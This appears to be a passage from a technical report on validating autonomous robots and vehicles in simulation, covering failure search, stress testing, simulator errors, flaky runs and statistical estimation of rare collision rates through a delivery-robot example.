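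A simulation can also match the behaviour of a whole group while getting its individual members wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in an experiment on cooperation. The agents could reproduce how cooperation developed in the group without behaving like the individual people. Similarly, if half the people on a real street always give way to the robot and half never do, a simulation in which every person gives way half the time will match the overall share. But if the robot meets each person on five mornings, half the real people will block it every time, compared with 1 in 32 of the simulated people. A robot that learns from these encounters would therefore learn different things in the simulation and on the real street.

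### When agents change one another

Simulation researchers call a collection of such agents a complex adaptive system if the agents interact and adapt, so that each one's actions change the situation for the others. In *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems*, Mittal and Risco-Martín discuss how to model these systems. The main difficulty is emergent behaviour, patterns in the whole that nobody can find by studying the parts separately, so validating the robot and each pedestrian alone is not enough.

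An invented example shows how this could affect the company's claim. Suppose the robot hits 1 in 2,000 people who deliberately step in front of it and 1 in 50,000 of everyone else, and the simulator reproduces both rates exactly. In the first week, 2% of people step in front of the robot, so it hits about 0.3 per 10,000. People then learn that it nearly always stops. When 20% of them step in front of it, it hits about 1.2 per 10,000 and exceeds the limit, although the robot and its collision rate for each group are unchanged. To predict this, the company would have to model how people's habits change and compare the model's predictions with observations over several months.

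Some emergent patterns come from the simulator itself. Mittal and Risco-Martín warn that a simulator made of several connected programs may process events in the wrong order and so produce group behaviour that does not exist in the world. For example, if the program always moves the robot before the pedestrians, the robot may reach narrow gaps first and the simulated pedestrians may learn to give way. Engineers can check for this by varying the order of the moves and shortening the time step. If the pattern disappears, it came from the program, but if it remains, they still need evidence that it occurs among real people. Mittal and Risco-Martín say that methods for validating such systems are still being defined.

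## Searching for failures

Realistic pedestrians are of little use if the robot never meets them in a situation it handles badly. In a predefined test design, engineers choose every run in advance, so when failures are rare, most runs end safely and reveal little. A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one:

1. Run a scenario in the simulator.
2. Score how close the robot came to failing.
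3. Propose a scenario that is likely to score worse, and return to step 1.

The search stops when its time runs out and produces a list of failing scenarios, with the settings needed to rerun each one. Engineers call this falsification, because one counterexample disproves a rule that something never happens. One counterexample does not disprove the company's claim, which allows one collision in 10,000 encounters. Because the program is designed to pick dangerous scenarios, the share of failures in a search also does not show how often the robot fails on the street. Engineers need other methods to estimate that rate.

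### Turning a rule into a score

Suppose the robot must never come within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian. If the program records only whether the robot kept this rule, a run in which it stopped three metres away looks the same as one in which it stopped 51 centimetres away. The program needs a number that shows which was closer to failure:

*score = smallest distance during the run − 0.5 metres*

A robot that comes no closer than 1.3 metres scores 0.8, and one that comes as close as 0.2 metres scores −0.3. A negative score means the robot broke the rule. Engineers often call this number a safety margin, but this report uses "score" to avoid confusion with the robot's braking margin.

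When checking for failures, the program should measure the distance between a robot and a person only while the robot is moving, because a person may walk right up to a robot that has stopped. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of rule in an emergency-braking test, where a car failed if it came within one metre of a pedestrian while still moving.

When there are several rules, the program can use the lowest of their scores, since breaking any one rule is a failure. This works only if the scores are comparable. Half a metre of clearance and half a minute of lateness are both 0.5, but they are not equally serious, so engineers have to rescale the scores or let the program track them separately.

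### Evolutionary search, worked by hand

An evolutionary search starts with a varied set of scenarios, keeps those with the worst scores, and combines and alters them to make new ones. Suppose a person is standing still in the delivery robot's path. The robot assumes that the paving has a grip of 0.6 and brakes so as to stop one braking margin short of the person. If the paving is more slippery than that, the robot stops later than it expects. The earlier formula for stopping distance gives

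*score = m − (v² / 2g) × (1/μ − 1/0.6) − 0.5*

where *m* is the braking margin, *v* the speed, *μ* the real grip and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The program may vary the braking margin from 0.5 to 2 metres, the speed from 1 to 3 metres per second and the grip from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Run | Braking margin (m) | Speed (m/s) | Grip | Score (m) | Where the scenario came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
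| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.33 | Random |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Random |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | Random |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.93 | Random |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.30 | −0.03 | Margin from run 2, the rest from run 3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | Margin from run 3, the rest from run 2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −0.24 | Run 5 with less grip |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | −0.27 | Run 5 with more speed |
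| 9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 | −0.57 | Speed from run 8, the rest from run 7 |

Runs 2 and 3 have the lowest scores of the first four, so the program combines them. Run 5 breaks the rule by three centimetres. In run 9 the score is below −0.5, which means the robot touches the person, at about 0.6 metres per second. A real search would take longer because it would also try and discard changes that make the encounter safer.

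The braking margin is one of the factors because the company's claim covers every margin the software can reach. If the robot instead learned a new rule for braking, the program could not set that rule directly. It would have to search for a series of experiences that teaches the robot a dangerous rule, such as a month of pedestrians who always step aside.

In their braking test, Sorokin and colleagues varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian stepped out. Each search began with 20 scenarios spread evenly over these factors and ran for three hours. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, the search completed an average of 360 runs of about 30 seconds each and found 76 failures. In a lane-change test of another driving system, each run took over five minutes. That search completed only 70 runs in six hours and found 16 failures.

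### Searching for the boundary between success and failure

When runs are slow, a metamodel can predict their scores and help the program choose which ones to simulate. Sorokin and colleagues compared their method with a search of this kind, which skipped the simulator whenever the metamodel clearly predicted a pass or a failure. The metamodel search found 164 failures per search in the braking test, more than twice as many as the search without a metamodel. But in a test where another car cut in, it found only 88, compared with 129 without a metamodel. A poor metamodel can lead a search away from real failures. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* describes a 2025 method that corrects the metamodel as results come in, though it still needs a reasonable initial metamodel.

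Metamodels can also help engineers find the boundary where a small change in the scenario turns success into failure. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built its Range Adversarial Planning Tool for this purpose. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, explain how it works:

1. The engineers list the factors to vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and the measures of success, such as reaching a waypoint or avoiding a forbidden area.
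2. The program runs some scenarios and fits a metamodel to their scores.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted scores vary sharply but it has few earlier runs nearby, then updates the metamodel. It repeats this until its computing budget runs out.
4. It groups runs with similar results and looks for neighbouring scenarios that belong to different groups.

The output is a set of these pairs. In one pair, an obstacle's horizontal position was 0.80 in the first scenario and 0.79 in the second. The vehicle hit something in the first scenario, but in the second it avoided the collision and abandoned its waypoint. Such pairs help engineers see what triggers a failure. They also save money by helping engineers avoid field tests whose results are already known, since those tests have little value.

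A boundary is especially useful for an adaptive robot because it shows how far the robot can safely adapt. At 2.5 metres per second on a grip of 0.3, the delivery robot breaks the half-metre rule once its braking margin falls below about 1.03 metres. The company could stop the software from shortening the margin below that limit in such conditions, provided the robot can detect how slippery the paving is.

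Randomness blurs the boundary between outcomes. Mullins and colleagues varied five factors to make 40,000 scenarios and ran each ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle completed its mission safely in one run, stayed safe but failed the mission in another, and completed it unsafely in a third. Its route hardly changed, but errors in its estimated position sometimes took it into a forbidden area or past its target. When the team made these errors larger, the tool eventually classed every scenario as lying on a boundary. The boundaries became clear again when the researchers grouped the runs by distances instead of by pass or fail. These boundaries showed where the vehicle's decisions changed, such as when to head home, but not how often its navigation errors caused a failure.

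### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any vehicle will crash if the simulated people around it behave badly enough. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. A learning program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following these instructions, and received a reward according to three rules:

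- If the run ended in a near collision, it received a fixed reward, which was zero or more.
- If the run ended without one, it lost points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
- At each step before the end, it received log *p*, where *p* is the probability density of the pilots' chosen movements.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one simulated pedestrian makes a single movement with a probability of 1 in 100, which adds −4.6 to the reward. Another makes three movements with a probability of 1 in 20 each, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 8,000 and adds −9.0. If both end in a collision, the program ranks the first sequence higher.

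Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a model based on American radar records, choosing positions likely to lead to trouble. For each one, a search program tried 2,000 sequences of up to 50 steps. It arranged the sequences in a tree and spent most of its time on promising branches, while still trying neglected ones. The program found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

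Several of these failures occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so a pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the program found cases where all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb instruction, so they came closer without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which shows that the search could find a real design weakness without access to the system's code.

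Testers soon applied the method to road vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures that were more likely to occur, using less computation.

*Autonomous Vehicle Design Conformity Validation in Simulation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Eleffendi and Akbas, 2025), a paper from the I/ITSEC defence conference, describes a test of a cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. A reinforcement learning program drove the front car, earning ten points for a crash and losing a point whenever it drove backwards. It trained on an ordinary computer for 10,000 attempts of up to 60 seconds each, and was causing crashes regularly after about 600. It learned to speed up, so that the car behind did too, and then brake. The reward did not limit how often it did this or how unusual its driving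 was, so the crashes show a weakness in the cruise control but not whether ordinary traffic would trigger it.

A later experiment with ships puts more weight on plausibility. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a program to steer two ships towards a third that had a collision-avoidance system. Each ship could change course up to five times, by at most 30 degrees. The reward first favoured courses that would intercept the third ship, then increasingly penalised abrupt changes. Training took ten million steps over 100 traffic situations. The program worked in other situations and could test a different version of the collision-avoidance system, so one round of training can serve several tests. However, a smooth course is not necessarily a likely one, and Lee and colleagues had a stronger basis for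 judging likelihood because their model came from radar records.

### Failures caused by the simulator

A search can find errors in the simulator as easily as errors in the robot. If a programming mistake makes the simulated tyres lose their grip at every joint between paving slabs, the search will soon fill its list of failures with collisions at those joints. Replaying the failures in a second simulator can expose such mistakes.

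Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both fast and detailed simulators. The fast simulators used simpler physics, and in the braking and cut-in tests they gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles instead of sensor data. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but most of the matches were passes. According to the published figures, only 6.5% of the failures in the fast simulator recurred in the detailed one for one system, and 9.3% for the other.

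These percentages are rough, because only about ten scenarios failed in both simulators. The published numbers also contradict the text about which kind of disagreement was more common. If the researchers swapped the two kinds when calculating the percentages, the correct values would be 11.3% and 25.4%. Either way, about three-quarters or more of the fast simulator's failures did not occur in the other simulator.

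The fast simulator also missed failures. When the researchers replayed a sample of its passing scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the lane-change test. Engineers therefore need to replay some passing scenarios too.

Sorokin and colleagues used these comparisons to train a program that predicts whether the two simulators will agree. Their search uses the fast simulator only when agreement seems likely. In the braking test, it found 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 76 when using the detailed simulator alone. In the lane-change test, it found 44 compared with 16. The predictions account for only part of this gain. They improved the lane-change result by 22% over choosing a simulator at random, so random choice would have found about 36 failures.

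*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead uses several simulators throughout the search to look for failures that do not depend on any one of them. This still cannot rule out an error that all the simulators share. If none of them includes wet leaves, for example, they may all produce the same wrong result.

A physical test is a stronger check than a second simulator. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* reports that engineers used the Johns Hopkins tool to develop field tests for underwater vehicles and ran them on real hardware at the US Navy's Keyport test site. This shows that simulated scenarios can become real tests, but there is much less evidence of how many simulated failures recur on real equipment than there is from second simulators.

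The company could recreate the delivery robot's run 9 on a track with a grip of 0.25, using a dummy and keeping the braking margin at one metre. It should repeat the stop several times and measure the gap between the robot and the dummy each time. If the real robot stops 20 centimetres short of the dummy, it has avoided a collision but broken the half-metre rule, and the engineers would learn more from the distance than from a pass or fail result.

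### Implausible scenarios

Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required very strange flying. In several, a pilot first moved against the instruction and only then obeyed it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. The researchers judged these cases extremely unlikely, and even rarer than their model suggested, because the simulator left out the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots receive. How well a reward for likely behaviour works therefore depends on the accuracy of the behaviour model.

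Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella warn in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* that using a single controller for all the surrounding traffic can also produce unrealistic or even invalid behaviour. They propose giving each road user an independent controller.

Engineers can check a suspicious failure by looking for its mildest version. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the robot's path at six metres per second and the robot hits them. The engineers can lower the pedestrian's speed step by step until the collision disappears. If it still happens at walking pace, it doesn't depend on the pedestrian running. If it happens only above five metres per second, they can ask how often people run that fast on pavements.

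Testers should also check whether any robot could have avoided the collision. At three metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, even a robot that brakes instantly needs 0.77 metres to stop, so it can't avoid someone who appears 0.7 metres ahead. A lower speed limit beside parked vans would help, but better software for detecting pedestrians would not.

### Many copies of one failure

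The four failures in the hand-worked search, in runs 5, 7, 8 and 9, all happen because the robot assumes more grip than the paving provides. If it measured the grip accurately, all four would disappear. An evolutionary search makes new scenarios from old failures and tends to produce failures with the same cause, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how much the search has discovered.

Sorokin and colleagues used a clustering program to group failures with similar measurements, such as the closest distance, the speed at that moment and the hardest braking. In the braking test, the metamodel search found 164 failures on average but covered only 11% of the groups. The search in the detailed simulator found fewer than half as many failures but covered 60% of the groups. The search that switched between simulators covered 94%.

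Failures grouped by similar measurements can still have different causes. The robot may stop 20 centimetres from a person because it saw them late or because the paving was wet, and the distances and speeds could be much the same in both cases. A more direct check is to fix one suspected cause and rerun all the failed tests, since any that still fail need another explanation.

### Runs that do not repeat

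The same scenario can pass once and fail the next time. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios run in CARLA may behave this way because of unintended randomness in the simulator, such as software bugs and graphics engine effects. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were unstable, depending on how it defined a failure. The two driving studies used different tests and definitions, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown.

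The randomness can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies how to isolate the cause of a failure when repeated runs of the same test give different results. Its cases include a lift controller that uses a randomised search, and a mobile robot whose simulation and communication software behave differently from run to run.

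A search makes this problem worse because it picks out the worst results. Suppose a program runs 500 scenarios once each, and each has a 2% chance of failing. It will report about ten failures, although the scenarios that failed are no more dangerous than the rest. If the engineers rerun one of them ten times, there is only an 18% chance that they see another failure.

It would still be wrong to dismiss such a failure as a fluke, because a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian is 200 times the company's limit. The engineers need to find out whether the randomness represents something real, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's hesitation, or comes from how the computer runs the simulation.

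Random seeds help engineers distinguish the randomness they built into a simulation from other sources of variation between runs. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of a program's random choices. Lee and colleagues saved the seeds for each step so that they could replay a near collision exactly. If a failure recurs with the same seeds but not with others, it depends on the built-in randomness. If it does not recur even with the same seeds, something else is affecting the run, such as the order in which parallel programs finish. Engineers should correct that before they trust the result.

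Repeating runs can take a long time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours. At the average length, repeating one scenario ten times takes more than two hours. Running most scenarios once and repeating only the failures and close calls saves time, but this will miss some scenarios that fail occasionally.

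### A search that finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the robot has none, or because the search was too short, started in the wrong place or used a misleading score. Lee and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied to the 82 starting positions from which they found no near collision. Their comparison with random simulation shows that finding no failures does not rule them out, since the random runs found no near collisions even though some were possible.

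In the cruise-control experiment, the learning program caused the fewest crashes within the 60-second limit when the front car started at 45 metres per second. Eleffendi and Akbas then let one run from that speed continue past the limit, and the cars crashed after 74 seconds. For the delivery robot, a time limit could similarly hide a failure that appears only after a long quiet spell has shortened the braking margin.

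Engineers can test the search program by planting a known fault. They might make the robot ignore pedestrians who approach from the left at dusk, then check whether the program finds the resulting collisions within its usual running time. If it doesn't, its failure to find anything in the normal software is weak evidence of safety. Finding the collisions gives some reassurance that the program would catch similar faults, but not faults that are harder to find.

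Testers can also restart the search from different scenarios and spread some of the runs evenly across the operating conditions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends evenly spread tests as a fallback when the cases that seem hardest reveal no failures. Even coverage is useful for a robot that learns, because its worst mistakes may occur in encounters that people consider easy.

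## Estimating how often the system fails

The council wants to know how often the delivery robot will hit someone, and the number of different failures the company finds in a search doesn't measure that. Fifty failures that each need black ice and a sprinting pedestrian may add up to less risk than one that happens whenever someone bends down to tie a shoelace. To estimate a rate, engineers need to sample encounters at random in realistic proportions, or correct exactly for any departure from them.

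### Counting clean encounters

The simplest evidence is a long run of encounters without a collision. If the robot's true collision rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent encounters all end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

After about 30,000 encounters without hitting anyone, the robot can be said with 95% confidence to hit at most 1 person in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if the robot hits no one in *n* encounters, the 95% upper limit on its hit rate is about 3/*n*.

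The 95% means that a robot whose failure rate is above the limit would pass the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely a low failure rate was before the test.

Even a robot that hits people at half the permitted rate would probably fail this test. It would have 1.5 collisions on average in 30,000 encounters, and only a 22% chance of having none. The company can improve the chances of passing by planning a longer test that allows a few collisions, provided it decides in advance how many to allow.

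| Collisions allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a robot at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 12 | 195,000 | 82% |

The company also can't keep repeating the test until the robot passes. A robot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The odds are the same if engineers change the software after each failed test but their changes have no effect.

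The encounters must also be independent. If the company runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, it has 30,000 runs but has sampled only 300 situations.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) reports that American drivers had one fatal crash for every 99 million miles in 2013, and that an average driver would need 6,877 years to cover that distance. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe. Simulated miles cost less, but they give the crash rate in the simulator, which may still differ from the rate on the road after the simulator has been checked against live data.

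### Measuring the rate itself

A limit may satisfy the council, but engineers who want to compare two versions of the robot need an estimate of the rate. The plain Monte Carlo method is to simulate random encounters and count the share that end in a collision. The standard error of this estimate, relative to the rate itself, is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

If the true rate is 1 collision in 10,000 encounters, reducing the estimate's relative standard error to 10% takes about a million runs. The 95% confidence interval would then be roughly 0.8 to 1.2 collisions per 10,000 encounters.

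The precision of the estimate comes almost entirely from the 100 or so collisions among the million runs. One computer would need 116 days to complete those runs at ten seconds each, or about 25 years at the 13 minutes per run that some detailed driving simulations take.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an encounter *x* on real pavements and *g*(*x*) its probability in the simulation. The estimated rate is

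(1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*),

where *I* is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. The ratio *f*/*g* is the weight of the run. An encounter that the simulation makes 500 times too common counts for one 500th as much, so the estimate is right on average. This holds for any choice of *g* that leaves a chance of every encounter in which the robot could fail.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the robot then hits them 1 time in 10, and it never hits anyone otherwise. The true rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The engineers make the pedestrian step out in half of all runs, which gives each of these collisions a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 5% of the runs now end in a collision, and 0.05 × 0.002 is again 1 in 10,000. The number of runs needed for a relative standard error of 10% is

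*n* = (1/0.1²) × (0.05 × 0.002² / 0.0001² − 1) = 100 × 19 = 1,900.

These 1,900 runs contain about 95 collisions, nearly as many as the million plain runs.

The method relies on knowing how often people really step out. If they do so in 3 of 1,000 encounters, the true collision rate is 3 in 10,000, and the company's estimate is too low by a factor of three. More simulation runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error. To measure the frequency to within 10%, the company would have to watch about 100,000 real encounters, which would include about 100 sudden steps. It could do this without hitting anyone by using a slow robot with a human minder, although people might behave differently around a robot that moves at full speed.

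### Accelerated evaluation of road vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to simulations of cars cutting in front of an automated vehicle. They took 403,581 lane changes from recordings of ordinary driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap it left and the time until the two cars would collide. They fitted probability distributions to these quantities and simulated a vehicle with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

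In the pedestrian example, the engineers knew which event to make more common. Zhao and colleagues used a program to work this out by the cross-entropy method:

1. The program simulates a batch of lane changes.
2. It picks out those that ended badly and weights them by how likely they are in real traffic.
3. It shifts the distributions of the gap and the time to collision towards these cases, and returns to step 1.

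They first estimated how often the vehicle came too close to the car cutting in. They needed 364 runs to get within 20% of the true rate with 80% confidence, compared with 5,900 for plain simulation. The 364 runs apparently leave out the cross-entropy search, which took ten rounds of 100 lane changes. If so, counting the search reduces the saving in runs to at most about fourfold.

The published speedup is much larger, 2,000 to 20,000 times, because it counts miles. Cars in the recordings drove 7.64 miles for each of these lane changes, while a simulated run began when the other car cut in and ended seconds later. For near misses, the distance fell by a factor of about 2,770. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of 16, and leaving out the uneventful driving for the remaining factor of about 170. The distance fell by a factor of 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries, because importance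 sampling saves more when the event is rarer.

Leaving out the driving between lane changes is reasonable for estimating crashes caused by cars cutting in. The vehicle can also crash in the miles that the simulation skipped, so the result is not its overall crash rate.

### Failures that the sampling misses

Importance sampling can greatly underestimate a failure rate without any sign of error. Suppose the delivery robot also hits 1 in 10,000 of the people who do not step out, perhaps because its vision software occasionally loses track of someone. The true rate is then about 2 in 10,000. The 1,900 runs include only 950 ordinary encounters, and there is a 91% chance that none of these ends in a collision. In that case, the company would report about 1 in 10,000 with a small margin of error. If one ordinary encounter did end in a collision, its weight of almost 2 would add about 10 per 10,000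 to the estimate, and the engineers might be tempted to discard it as an outlier.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns that this danger is greatest for black-box systems. The usual proofs that importance sampling is efficient depend on knowing the system's structure, which nobody knows for a vehicle controlled by a neural network. The paper's method trains a second neural network to predict which conditions lead to failure, then uses its predictions to find the "dominating points", roughly the most likely conditions in each part of the failure region, and concentrates the sampling there. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) develops this method further.

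The method comes with a "relaxed efficiency certificate", which guarantees accurate bounds on the failure rate but not an accurate estimate of it. An upper bound is enough to support a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000", although a loose one could lead to rejecting a robot that meets that limit. For a black box, any such guarantee must rest on some assumption about where failures can lie, since a finite number of runs can't rule out an isolated failure elsewhere.

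### Dense reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues needed only three numbers to describe a lane change, but in ordinary traffic many vehicles make decisions several times a second. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. With 100 decisions, the weight is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and nearly 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1. A few runs with very large weights could then determine the estimate.

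Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoid this by leaving nearly all of the traffic's behaviour natural. A neural network sets when the most critical nearby vehicle should do something hostile, such as cutting in, and with what probability. They train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the uncertainty of the estimated crash rate falls. Most moments in traffic hold no danger, so they delete these from the training data and join up the rest, which is why they call the method dense. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress.

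They then counted how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
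| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the tracks, a real car drove among simulated vehicles. Nobody can drive 25 million plain tests on a track, so the figures for plain testing there are calculated, and the rate from the 156 tests has not been checked directly. Feng and colleagues did check the estimate for the two-lane highway by running 234 million plain tests, and the two estimates agreed within their margins of error. But at the published rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests, those plain tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison would have revealed a twofold error but could easily have missed one of 20%.

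They also found the kind of silent underestimate that Arief and colleagues describe. When they collected the training data with the same network they were training, the traffic became more hostile and crashes became more common, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate came out too low. They noticed the error by comparing the estimate with plain tests, which a company using the method to avoid such tests could not do. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

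The experiments varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so the rates do not account for rain, darkness or failed sensors. The rates also apply only to traffic that behaves like the model. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods in general for relying on simplified traffic models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

Later work has tried to improve both the sampling and the realism. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) describes how to learn the distribution of risky events from natural driving data with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a simulator that builds on dense reinforcement learning. The simulator uses data from real accidents to set how often different hazards occur, so that its overall accident rate matches real statistics. This only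 partly addresses the threefold error in the pedestrian example. The overall rate could be right even if the simulator had too many cars cutting in and too few running red lights, and an automated vehicle may handle one much better than the other.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an independent body run such tests before companies deploy vehicles in large numbers. Their scheme uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate. It also includes a set of fixed scenarios modelled on a human driving test, partly because of an earlier finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a method that spends most of its runs on hostile drivers could include too few ordinary encounters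 to reveal the most common crashes, just as 950 were too few for the delivery robot.

### Combining live and simulated runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs. Another technique, the method of control variates, reduces the number of live ones. The company repeats each live run in the simulator under the same conditions, then simulates many more runs that have no live counterpart. Its estimate of the real average is

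*live average + β × (simulated average over the extra runs − simulated average over the paired runs)*,

where *β* is a factor that the engineers fit to the pairs.

Suppose the robot stops on average 1.1 metres from a dummy in 19 live trials. The simulator gives an average of 1.3 metres for the same 19 trials and 1.4 metres over 10,000 other simulated trials. The 19 trials were therefore slightly harder than usual. With *β* = 1, the company adds the 0.1-metre difference to its live average, which gives 1.2 metres. The simulator's error of 0.2 metres doesn't affect the correction, because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

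The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between live and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with *n* pairs and *k* extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of

1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*).

With a correlation of 0.9 and enough extra simulated runs to make the simulated average practically exact, this is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so 19 live runs give as precise an estimate as 100 would without simulation. With 1,000 extra runs the company would need 21 live runs for the same precision, and with only 100 extra runs it would need 44. If the correlation were 0.5, it would need at least 75 live runs, however many extra runs it simulated.

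Luo and colleagues tested the method on a car and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items.

| Test | Correlation | Saving in live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions: closest distance to another vehicle | 0.995 | 138 paired drives matched 807 live-only drives |
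| Four-legged robot: error in following a commanded speed | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Arm with software trained on one task: success score | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm with general-purpose software, four starting positions: success score | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same arm and software, three starting positions: success score | −0.05 | None |

The car's result is close to the best possible. With 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated runs, even a perfect simulator could only have matched 919 live drives. The simulator had reconstructed the scenes the car drove through, which probably explains much of the correlation.

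For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could no longer count towards the estimate, and its variance fell by only 6% overall.

The last two rows of the table come from the same robot, software and simulator. When Badithela and colleagues dropped the hardest starting position, the arm succeeded more consistently, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A company therefore can't measure the correlation once and assume it holds under other conditions.

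At a correlation of 0.72, the control-variate formula predicts that simulation can reduce the number of real-world trials needed by about half, twice the reduction Badithela and colleagues achieved. They used a more cautious calculation because engineers have to estimate the variance from the same few pairs of real and simulated runs, and may underestimate it. When they tested the methods with one simulator in place of the real world, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less reliably as they added simulated runs. Their own intervals contain the true average with the stated confidence for any number of trials, provided that the trials are a random sample. Luo and colleagues note that live testers tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes, so this condition is often hard to meet.

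These methods work well for averages such as stopping distance but help much less with collisions. If collisions are about equally rare in simulation and in live testing, a correlation of 0.9 means that about 90% of simulated collisions also happen when the company repeats the run live. In Sorokin and colleagues' comparison of two simulators, at most about a quarter of failures recurred, and a correlation of 0.25 reduces the number of live encounters needed by only about 6%. Even at 0.9, measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% would take 190,000 live encounters instead of a million. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

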